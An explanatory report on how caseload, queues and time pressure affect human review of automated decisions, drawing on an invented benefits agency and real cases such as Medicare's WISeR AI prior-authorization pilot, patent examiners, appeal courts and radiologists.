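According to Elsheikh (2015), the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a lower figure in 2011, with a laboratory's screeners averaging no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count and screening for at most seven hours. They should also examine at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the share that turn out to be abnormal if that is higher, which limits how much time they can save by skipping full examinations. In an eight-hour day, screeners should have a lunch break and two shorter breaks away from the microscope, and they may not work through them. The Indianapolis screeners' usual pace is about 66 slides a day by the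 FDA's count.

Even 70 slides a day may be too many for screening without a computer. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) reviewed three large trials and found that computer-assisted screening compared less well with manual screening when the manual screeners had at least six minutes a slide and did no more than 50 a day. Daily limits elsewhere are 25 to 50 slides in Italy, 32 in the UK, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada, according to PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists. The Wadsworth Center's 2026 document of proposed revisions to New York State's laboratory standards includes a limit of 80. The range of these limits suggests that the time a slide needs is not settled.

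The benefits agency could use the same method without adopting its number. If a standard 12-minute case counts as one, a simple file counts as half and a disputed household as two and a half. The 240 files on an ordinary day still add up to 240, but the same number of files would have a higher total on a day with more disputes than usual. Each reviewer could have a personal limit of about 26 weighted cases, based on their own measured hours and catch rate.

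A limit like this protects the time each case gets, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases. A slide over the limit waits for another day or another screener. At the agency, proposals that nobody reviews by the deadline take effect. On a peak day, a strict limit would leave 188 of the 450 proposals unreviewed that evening, and whether those claimants get a review before the deadline depends on how soon the reviewers can catch up.

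## Peaks, queues and backlog limits

How soon reviewers catch up after a peak depends on how much time they have to spare on ordinary days. The ten reviewers at the invented agency have a total of 270 spare minutes a day, enough for about 22 extra cases, so a backlog that builds up in two weeks can take months to clear. Even in weeks when the team has enough time for every case, some cases have to wait.

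### Why queues form below capacity

Suppose 200 proposals arrive on Monday and 280 on Tuesday. The average is 240 a day, which is below the agency's daily capacity of 262. On Monday the reviewers finish early, with time for 62 more cases, but they can't save that time for Tuesday. On Tuesday they complete 262 cases and leave 18 for Wednesday. If Wednesday is an ordinary day, they have just enough spare time to clear those 18, but a second busy day would add to the backlog.

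If the team could handle 300 cases a day, neither day would end with unfinished cases. As the average workload gets closer to capacity, ordinary variation leaves cases unfinished more often, and it takes longer to clear them on quiet days. Long cases have the same effect on a smaller scale, because simple files wait while several reviewers are busy with disputed households.

Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, for the average wait before anyone starts on a case. With u for utilisation, it is:

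W = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

The first factor measures congestion. The second measures variability, where c is the standard deviation of the time a case takes divided by the average time. The third is the average time one case occupies the team, which equals the reviewer minutes the case needs (m) divided by the reviewer minutes the team supplies per clock minute (C).

| Utilisation (u) | Congestion factor u/(1 − u) |
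|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 0.91 | 10.1 |
| 0.95 | 19.0 |

Raising the workload from 0.85 to 0.95 of review capacity adds about 12% more work but more than triples the wait. If the workload stays at or above capacity, the wait grows without limit.

On an ordinary day at the agency, utilisation is about 0.914, which gives a congestion factor of 10.7 when calculated before rounding. With 180 six-minute cases and 60 half-hour cases, the variability factor is 0.875. Ten reviewers working at once finish a 12-minute case every 1.2 minutes on average. Multiplying the three figures gives an average wait of 11 minutes, which should not be a concern. Waits are longer with a smaller group. If only six reviewers can take the hard cases, their utilisation is 0.95 and those cases wait 50 minutes on average.

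The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that real work tends to come in bursts, such as around deadlines. They give an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman that replaces the 1 in the variability factor with a measure of how bursty arrivals are. If that measure were 4 at the agency, the average wait would be about 30 minutes. For a team of ten, this kind of fluctuation causes waits of minutes or hours. Waits of several days usually mean that more work arrived than the team could do, or that something other than reviewing held up the cases.

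### Missed errors and skipped cases

Missed errors may come back as complaints, which take 45 minutes each. If the agency had no separate appeals team, these complaints would use up all the reviewers' spare time on an ordinary day. Utilisation would then reach 1, and the reviewers would never work off even a small backlog.

This rework also makes the time per case less predictable, which raises the variability factor and lengthens the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, it takes half an hour of checking, but 15% of drafts come back later for long corrections. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 42 minutes with the drafts and 33 without. The drafts shorten the wait only when roughly three or more tasks arrive every four hours.

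Rework would hardly discourage managers at the agency from rushing reviews. Cutting reviews from 12 minutes to 8 saves four minutes per case, and the extra missed errors add back only about half a minute of complaint handling. Each missed error would have to take the team nearly five and a half hours to handle before rushing stopped saving time. Most of the harm from missed errors falls on claimants and isn't counted in the reviewers' hours.

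Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how much checking makes sense when other cases are waiting. In their model, the reviewer glances at a case, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above a threshold:

π* = θ/(kK)

K is the harm a missed error does, and k is again the reviewer's skill at checking. θ is the harm from the delay that a little more review causes for the cases behind. When the queue is long, θ is high, so a case must have a higher chance of error before the reviewer checks it. The reviewer lets more cases through unchecked and spends less time on the others. In one illustration, the number of cases arriving stays the same but risky ones become more common. The threshold for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so the reviewer becomes less willing to check a doubtful case when there are more of them.

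This is a mathematical result, and nobody has tested it on reviewers. The model assumes a single team with a fixed capacity, random arrivals, visible signs of risk, and missed errors that do the same harm however long the review took. It also assumes that the reviewer gives that harm its full weight. At the agency, the claimant suffers the harm, so a manager may well underestimate it and accept more skipped cases than they would under the model's assumption.

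Even a conscientious reviewer has a reason to skip cases if they care about the people further back in the queue, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or automation bias. Telling reviewers to be thorough doesn't remove that reason.

### A ten-day peak

Suppose 400 proposals a day arrive at the agency for ten working days. This peak is lower than the week of 450 a day in the earlier examples, but it lasts twice as long. The reviewers still spend 12 minutes on each case. Their capacity is 262.5 cases a day before rounding, so the backlog grows by 137.5 cases a day and reaches 1,375 by the end of the peak.

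Arrivals then return to 240 a day. The time to clear the backlog is its size divided by the spare capacity:

1,375 ÷ (262.5 − 240) ≈ 61 working days

The backlog from a two-week peak therefore takes about twelve weeks to clear if nobody falls ill and no second peak arrives. Recovery time is very sensitive to spare capacity because there is so little of it. One extra trained reviewer after the peak would cut recovery to 28 working days, and two would cut it to 18.

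A peak that returns every month is worse. In a week of 450 cases a day, the backlog grows by about 937 cases. The next three ordinary weeks can clear only 337 of those, so the backlog grows by 600 cases each month. After the first month, a manager might attribute the remaining cases to an unusually bad week.

### How many cases can safely wait

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue with the wait. It holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run:

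L = λW

L is the average number of cases waiting, λ is the number that pass through per day, and W is the average wait in days.

The agency can use this to set a backlog limit, the largest number of waiting cases that it can still decide within the deadline. Suppose the deadline is five working days and reviewers take the oldest case first. While there is a backlog, they complete 262.5 cases a day. A new case waits until they have finished everything ahead of it, so its wait in days is the length of the queue divided by 262.5. For a wait of five days, the limit is 262.5 × 5, or about 1,312 cases.

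The backlog stays within this limit for the first nine days of the ten-day peak, reaching 1,237 proposals at the end of the ninth. On the tenth day it exceeds the limit by about 62 proposals. These would reach their deadline unreviewed and take effect, and about six of them would be wrong. Each further day at 400 proposals would add about 137 more unreviewed proposals, about 14 of them wrong.

An agency that waits until its backlog reaches 1,312 cases to call for help has waited too long. If help takes three days to arrive, the backlog will grow by another 412 cases in the meantime, so the agency should call at about 900. In this peak, the backlog reaches that level on the seventh day.

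A limit set in minutes of work is safer than one set in cases. Five days of reviewing amount to 15,750 minutes, or 1,312 cases at 12 minutes each. If half the waiting cases were disputed households, the average case would take 18 minutes. A backlog of 1,000 cases would then need 18,000 minutes, which is over the limit even though 1,000 is below 1,312.

### Which cases to take first

Taking the oldest case first is easy to explain to claimants, and the backlog limit depends on it. A manager under pressure to reduce the count may prefer to start with the simple cases, which are shorter. If the usual mix holds, 300 of the 400 proposals on each day of the peak are simple and 100 are hard. Reviewers who do all the simple ones first have time for 45 hard ones. The backlog then grows by 55 cases a day instead of 137 and reaches 550 after ten days, under the limit of 1,312.

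But all 550 are hard cases, and together they take as much work to review as the 1,375 mixed ones. Reviewers complete only 45 a day, so hard cases that arrive from the fifth day of the peak onwards start to miss the five-day deadline. People in disputed households would lose their payments without review, even though the chart showed fewer cases waiting than before.

If the team can't reach every case in time, it makes sense to start with the cases where a minute of review prevents the most harm. That depends on how likely the proposal is to be wrong, how much a mistake would hurt the claimant, and how long the check takes. A proposal to stop someone's whole income should probably go ahead of a small deduction. But any ranking can leave some people at the back indefinitely, so the agency would also need a rule that moves a case to the front once it is, say, four days old. In fraud work, a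 fixed ranking is also open to abuse. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people who learn which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, and they suggest making some checks random.

The best order also depends on the default outcome. At the agency, an unreviewed proposal takes effect, so claimants bear the consequences of the backlog. The agency's figures may improve, because expired cases leave the queue. If proposals instead waited for review while payments continued, public funds would bear the cost, and some claimants might later have to repay more. Dropping an alert has no consequence for the organisation that day, but whatever caused the alert continues.

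### Patients waiting for approval

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, started a pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Doctors in six states now request approval before providing any of 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, and by default the treatment waits for a decision. Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI.

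The companies should normally answer requests within three days, and a clinician must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Software can approve a request without a clinician. Doctors may skip submitting a request, but the claim then goes to review before Medicare pays, so the work moves to another queue.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the pilot's records. Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that they show widespread delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. EFF published a second batch of records in October with Cohen and Guariglia (2026), *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. This batch includes letters from CMS to the companies. In one, sent on 6 February, CMS complained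 to the New Jersey company Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. By Little's law, a steady queue of 459 cases means an average wait of three days only if the company sends out 153 letters a day.

Senator Cantwell's office (2026) wrote to the health secretary that procedures Washington State hospitals typically used to complete within two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. In a report, the office said that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took an average of 15 to 20 days in April, up from one to three before the pilot, and that almost 100 patients were waiting for injections. If those patients waited about as long as the average, it took only five to seven new requests a day to keep 100 people waiting. If each request took three days, the same number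 of requests would keep 15 to 20 people waiting.

Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Virtix Health, the state's contractor, blamed the early delays on an unexpectedly high volume of requests. After Virtix decides, the request enters a second queue, where another contractor issues a tracking number that Medicare requires for payment. This step takes a further 48 to 72 hours, according to Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*. A patient can therefore wait most of a week even when the company meets its three-day limit.

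Some of these delays came from software problems rather than a shortage of reviewers. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. Arizona's contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters by late February, according to Hanson, and told CMS that the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. The records that EFF describes show how long requests waited, but they don't separate the time clinicians spent on them from the time lost to software.

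The number of denials is also in dispute. EFF says two companies alone denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, gives 5,944 for two companies over three months, citing the same release of records. EFF also says that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. Neither total shows how many denials were wrong.

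CMS told the Seattle Times that it monitors turnaround times and that delays can lead to corrective action. The agency demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. Genzeon took full responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said the pilot aims "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care", according to *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

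The financial incentives are weak protection against delay. CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, unless the patient wins on appeal. Poor quality scores, which partly reflect timeliness, reduce that payment by only 5% to 10%, according to EFF. The companies bear the cost of resubmitted requests, which gives them a reason to get the first decision right, but the government pays other contractors to handle appeals. Bartolucci and Vivo warn generally that a process looks cheaper than it is when someone else corrects its errors.

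Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. This made approval the default, so Medicare would bear the risk of paying for unnecessary care, but patients wouldn't have to wait for a review that the company couldn't yet carry out. For a short period, and for services that aren't dangerous in themselves, this seems better than 83 days without an answer. It would be harder to defend for a procedure that could injure a patient who didn't need it.

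The pilot is still running. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the programme in place expires on 11 December 2026.

### Carers' debts and unopened alerts

In Britain, unread alerts left thousands of carers in debt. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Carer's Allowance to people who look after someone for at least 35 hours a week. A carer who earns even £1 more than the weekly limit loses the whole week's allowance. DWP receives payroll data from the tax authority, HMRC, and its system produces an alert when a carer's earnings appear too high. For years, staff looked into only about half of these alerts. Payments continued in the meantime, and DWP later asked carers to repay the money.

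In 2024–25, Carer's Allowance was £81.90 a week. A carer just over the earnings limit would have owed about £328 if staff had acted on an alert within four weeks, but £4,259 after a year. By 2024, more than 130,000 carers owed a total of about £250 million. Not all of that came from unread alerts, since carers also had a duty to report their earnings. But Liz Sayce's independent review for the government, published in November 2025, attributed the overpayments mainly to system failures, not deliberate rule-breaking.

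The carer's debt grew for as long as an alert went unread, though ignoring it may have looked lenient because nobody lost a payment that week. This case doesn't quite match either Block's alerts, where delay mostly harmed other people, or the invented agency's proposals, where a claimant is safe until the decision takes effect. DWP has since added staff, aiming to check every alert.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

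On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. According to the company's post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer in already congested streets, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

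The cars' requests queued in the same way as decisions about a person's rights, but with a deadline of seconds. The waiting-time formula would have been a poor guide to staffing because it assumes that requests arrive independently, and here a single event caused a great many cars to send the same request at once. A benefits agency could face a similar surge if a faulty data feed or a changed rule produced thousands of proposals overnight.

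Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, a citywide power cut could generate far more requests at once, which was hard to foresee from the earlier outages. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests for help.

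## What happens to review quality when time per case falls

The quickest way to shrink a backlog is to spend less time on each case. At the invented agency, cutting reviews from 12 minutes to 8 would lower the catch rate from 75% to 63%, according to the curve from the reviewers' trial. That curve relies on an assumed formula, though, and the Indianapolis study of hurried cervical screeners followed only three people.

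There is far more data on American patent examiners and appeal judges. Both groups had less time per case for reasons unrelated to the cases, which makes their experience close to an experiment. Much like people who review automated decisions, they had to choose between letting something stand and doing the work of showing what was wrong with it.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

A patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (prior art), and decides whether the invention deserves a patent. US law presumes that it does, so the examiner must grant the patent unless they set out a ground for rejection. The Patent Office sets the hours allowed per application according to the technical field and the examiner's grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10% to 15%. For artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from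 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these promotions to see what the same people do with less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications, of which 68% ended in a patent. In their main analysis, grant rates rose with every promotion and were 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. The increase was 9 to 11 points in stricter analyses that accounted for years of experience or followed only examiners who rose through every grade.

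The examiners also searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of listed prior art that they had found themselves fell by four percentage points. They relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner usually has to argue that combining several earlier documents would have been obvious. Rejections of inventions as useless or outside patent law, which need no search, didn't fall.

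These results are hard to explain by anything other than time. Comparing each examiner before and after promotion rules out the possibility that the office simply promotes lenient people. Within a technical field, supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received better ones. From GS-12 upwards, examiners had the same mix of large and small applicants at every grade, although the most junior examiners had slightly more small ones.

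Experience also doesn't explain why grant rates jump at each promotion. Examiners who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about seven percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade, so they seem to have become stricter with practice.

Lighter supervision is the most serious rival explanation, since the last two promotions also let examiners approve more of their work alone. But grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, when the formal supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax their oversight as examiners are promoted. They doubt that this explains the pattern, because supervisors would have to relax abruptly at each promotion and then slowly tighten again. They also argue that examiners who were merely shirking would have no particular reason to give up obviousness rejections. This argument is weaker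 because someone who wants to avoid work might well start with the most laborious task.

The data also doesn't show which patents were wrongly granted. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they look for signs that the extra patents were poor. Patents granted at GS-14 were 21 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted at GS-7. This suggests that the GS-14 patents were worth less to their owners, but it doesn't show that they were invalid.

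Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would grant 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. If most of those extra patents were mistakes, the office wrongly granted tens of thousands of patents a year.

Unlike a promotion, a benefits agency's peak is temporary. Reviewers might handle a week of haste better than years of it, or they might do worse because they have no time to adjust.

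### Appeal judges with 40% more cases

In 2002, the US Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. Its immigration appeals board sped up its decisions, often giving no reasons, and far more people took their cases to the federal appeals courts. Most of these cases went to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, but Congress created no new judgeships.

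Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, studied how the surge affected the courts' other work, using civil appeals about matters such as contracts, copyright and discrimination. Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed the lower court's ruling, at least in part, in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the extra caseload had lowered both rates by about four percentage points. Reversal rates hardly moved in the nine other regional circuits Huang used for comparison, where the surge was much smaller.

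Huang's design is persuasive because he measured civil cases. If he had found that immigration appeals failed more often, the reason might have been that more people were bringing weak ones. Civil appeals were unrelated to the deportation drive. Immigration appeals also skip the trial courts, so they couldn't have affected civil cases there. The fall remained when Huang left out people without lawyers, and when he also left out cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with immigration work.

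The Second Circuit had come under similar pressure a few years earlier. By the spring of 1998, five of its 13 seats were vacant because the Senate had not confirmed replacements, and the chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell while the seats were empty and recovered after the Senate filled four of them later that year. Huang shows this in graphs but gives no percentage.

Politics probably doesn't explain that dip. Republicans had appointed most of the judges who left, and a Democratic president chose the new ones, so the court moved in the same political direction both when reversals fell and when they recovered.

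Reversals may have dropped because agreeing with the lower court takes less time. Ruggero Aldisert, an appeal judge, warned in 1997 that judges might affirm some rulings because reversing them requires "a time-consuming, researched opinion". Huang's data can't confirm this because it covers whole courts rather than individual judges, and clerks and other staff may have changed how they prepared cases. Huang also warns against expecting the same four-point fall elsewhere, because the number of cases is a poor measure of the hours they take.

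The courts may not have made more mistakes. Huang suggests that lighter scrutiny can be sensible for an overloaded court. Appeal judges can hope to improve on a trial judge's ruling partly because they have more time to think, and without that time they may introduce errors by reversing it. This defence is reasonable when another judge has already considered the case, but much less convincing for a benefits agency, where the reviewer may be the first person to read the file.

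The courts could review lower-court rulings less strictly without changing their official standards, so the Supreme Court would have had trouble noticing the change from written opinions. An agency's reviewers can also become less strict without any change to the written procedure.

Suppose the invented agency's override rate fell from 10% to 6% on a peak day. Reviewers would change 27 of the 450 proposals. Even if all 27 changes were right, 18 of the 45 wrong proposals would go through, compared with about 11 at the agency's target catch rate.

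### Radiologists reading at double speed

Radiologists have tested the effect of speed more directly, but on a very small scale. Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed (10%) and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed (27%). Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

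The difference is probably not due to chance, but with 12 cases per person at each speed, the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to ordinary work. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, reports that the radiologists Muroff and Berlin criticise many articles on reading speed for generalising from a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

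Another small study found no sign that errors come from haste. Lazic compared how long radiologists had spent on scans with reporting discrepancies and on control scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*. CT scans with discrepancies had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

This is useful evidence that a short reading time does not prove a careless reading. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a radiologist speeds up, because difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. A radiologist can spend as long rushing through a hard scan as reading an easy one carefully.

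The effect of speed probably depends on the material. Radiologists lose relatively little accuracy when they read simple X-rays quickly but usually lose more on complex CT scans, according to *Computed tomographic colonography*, an article about how fast radiologists should report bowel scans.

AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that errors in brain and spine imaging were more common on shifts with more scans to read, and that they tended to be failures to see something rather than to interpret it correctly. These missed findings resemble the patent examiners' reduced searching.

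Hurrying doesn't increase every kind of error, though. In an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all managed with half their usual time, and they raised fewer false alarms under pressure, but they said they couldn't have kept up that pace. The Indianapolis screeners also reported fewer slides as abnormal when they sped up.

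At a hospital in Shanghai, senior radiologists check every emergency report that a junior colleague writes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, found that the seniors made clinically relevant corrections to 23% of 8,338 reports. The rate fell from 28.9% in the first hours of day shifts to 22.2% later on, and from 22.9% to 19.0% over night shifts. These declines might look like another sign of weakening review.

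Tired seniors may have missed more errors, but the juniors also had fewer reports to write. The volume fell from about 30 reports an hour to 24 during the day and from 30 to 10 at night. If the juniors used the extra time to write better reports, the seniors had fewer errors to correct.

### Reviewing an algorithm's advice

A reviewer who is short of time can accept a system's recommendation instead of fully judging the case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how much people do this. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

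Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their own earlier estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those averages, a pathologist whose own estimate was 20% and who saw an AI estimate of 40% would give a final answer of about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The increase is statistically significant but small.

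The countdown didn't make people abandon correct judgements more often. In 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each), someone who was on the right side of a 25% threshold before seeing advice moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In these cases, estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to make that difference reliable.

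The 7% also understates the risk of bad advice, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start. When the pathologist was right at first and the advice was wrong, the chance of switching to a wrong answer must have been higher than 7%.

Under the countdown, the pathologists' average error fell from 15.3 percentage points alone to 12.2 with the AI. But when pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, they gave up a correct judgement 38 times and corrected a wrong one only 29 times. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from a pile of cases.

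Whether haste increases reliance on a system seems to depend on when people see its advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises several experiments on this. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start of the task, and participants were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the advice only after people had made an initial decision. In that experiment, more time made participants more likely to change their minds and accept the advice.

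Time pressure therefore strengthened the AI's influence in one experiment and weakened it in the other. In both, people in a hurry stayed closer to where they had started. This is an argument for the practice in some radiology departments of recording a judgement before seeing the system's answer, though doing so takes longer. When Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medications under time pressure, participants responded faster if they saw the advice before deciding than if they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy.

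The participants in these three experiments were not experts in the tasks, but Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 doctors and other medical providers. The providers had limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They were more likely to decide correctly with a summary of the patient's information and an AI recommendation than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Good advice can make up for some of the time a reviewer lacks, but a reviewer is still needed to catch bad advice.

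Taking longer over a decision doesn't always make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people recruited online to diagnose a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a larger bonus, which they could lose by making mistakes. This group took longer over their decisions than the other group but followed wrong advice more often.

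Overall, people who deliberated longer were more likely to keep their own correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong, but this benefit disappeared when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure and under pressure may have deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. An agency that gives its reviewers more time but punishes them for every override that turns out badly could similarly lose the benefit of the extra time.

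Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged or forbade overrides, had several of these problems at once. From 2014, their system used a short questionnaire to assign each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could get. Advisers changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. A short questionnaire is unlikely to place more than 99% of people correctly, so advisers probably left some errors uncorrected.

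Panoptykon's explanations for why Polish advisers rarely overrode the system include lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react and belief that the system was objective. The Polish case therefore can't show how much lack of time contributed on its own. If managers forbid overrides, halving the caseload may do very little to improve reviews.

### Twice as many code changes

Some of the best evidence that people can handle much more work without more visible failures comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Developers propose code changes in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes become part of the product. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, but the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

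Reverts would probably have increased if review had been the main protection against changes that break the product and reviewers had started letting many more of those changes through. Reviewers may have kept up, the AI-assisted code may have contained fewer serious errors, or automated tests may have caught problems before they did damage. Any of these would be good for the firm, and the result is a reason not to assume that doubling the volume always ruins quality.

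Reverts are a poor measure of missed errors because they happen only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. Developers can instead fix a mistake with another change, which adds to their output rather than counting against it. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Even if the share of changes reverted stays constant, twice as many changes mean twice as many reverts for users and colleagues to deal with.

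Reverts also don't measure whether anyone still understands the code. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced developers programming tasks with a limit of either one hour or four hours, and let them use any AI tools. They estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI and what share of those steps the tools had saved. The share was 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit. Developers with less time reused the AI's output more directly and iterated less with the AI.

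The developers who handed more of the work to the AI generally understood the resulting code less well, although some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks and understood the code well. Two simpler measures, the share of AI-written code that people kept and their own reports of mental effort, did not differ significantly between the groups. An organisation that relied on such measures could wrongly conclude that a tight deadline had no effect.

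Padmakumar and colleagues expected time pressure to increase reliance and used the experiment mainly to check that their measure would detect the increase. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the measure than about how much a deadline matters in ordinary work.

At a benefits agency, the closest thing to a revert is a payment that staff restore after a complaint. This is an even weaker signal because it depends on the claimant complaining. A developer whose product crashes usually finds out quickly and can undo the change, but a claimant may not understand the decision, may miss the time limit, or may assume the agency is right. The share of payments the agency restores could therefore stay level during a peak even if reviewers missed many more errors.

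### The outcome that takes least work

In much of this evidence, people who ran short of time became more likely to choose the outcome that took them least work. For patent examiners, that meant granting the patent; for appeal judges, it probably meant leaving the lower court's ruling alone; and for Polish advisers, it meant keeping the profile shown on the screen. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a longer queue also makes the reviewer let more cases through unchecked.

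Hurried reviewers can also drift towards strictness. The recruiters in the ICO's case study saved time by rejecting low-scoring candidates at a glance. If rejecting a patent took one click and granting it required a long written justification, hurried examiners might well reject too many. Hurried reviewers seem to favour whichever outcome takes less work, but this is an inference, because none of these researchers varied the amount of work each outcome takes while keeping everything else the same. It still fits the patent and court evidence better than a general loss of accuracy would. If tired or hurried examiners had simply made more random mistakes, they would have wrongly rejected more patents as well as wrongly granting more.

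Part of the drift occurs because examiners search less. An examiner who hasn't found the earlier invention can't cite it, however willing they are to reject the application. Reviewers need more time or better information to solve that problem. An organisation can more easily change the work that follows when a reviewer suspects an error.

At the invented agency, recording a decision takes two minutes on average. Suppose confirming a proposal takes one minute, while changing it takes 11 because the reviewer has to write out the reasons. If reviewers change one proposal in ten, the average is still two minutes. On a peak day, reviewers have seven minutes per case. Opening the file and recording a change would take 12 minutes, not counting reading time, so each change uses time that other claimants need. A reviewer who has doubts about a proposal but no firm proof therefore has a strong reason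 to confirm it.

If the agency also required written reasons for confirmations, even one extra minute for each of 405 confirmations would take up about an eighth of the team's time on a peak day, and reviewers would soon start reusing a standard sentence. The agency would probably do better to make stopping a doubtful proposal as quick as confirming it. A reviewer could put the proposal on hold with one click, the payment would continue, and someone would write up the reasons after the peak.

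That could lead hurried reviewers to hold too many proposals instead of too few, since they might hold anything that looked complicated, at public expense. They would also still have to write up each hold. If they held 45 proposals on a peak day and each took ten minutes to write up, they would need 450 minutes, more than the whole team has to spare on an ordinary day.

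## Cover for absent reviewers

The invented agency has 270 spare minutes a day only when all ten reviewers are at work. If each is away on 10% of days, nine come in on average, and average capacity falls from 262 cases a day to 236. On an ordinary day 240 cases arrive, so the backlog grows by about four cases a day even without a peak. The backlog would reach its limit in about 15 months, slowly enough for a manager to miss the trend.

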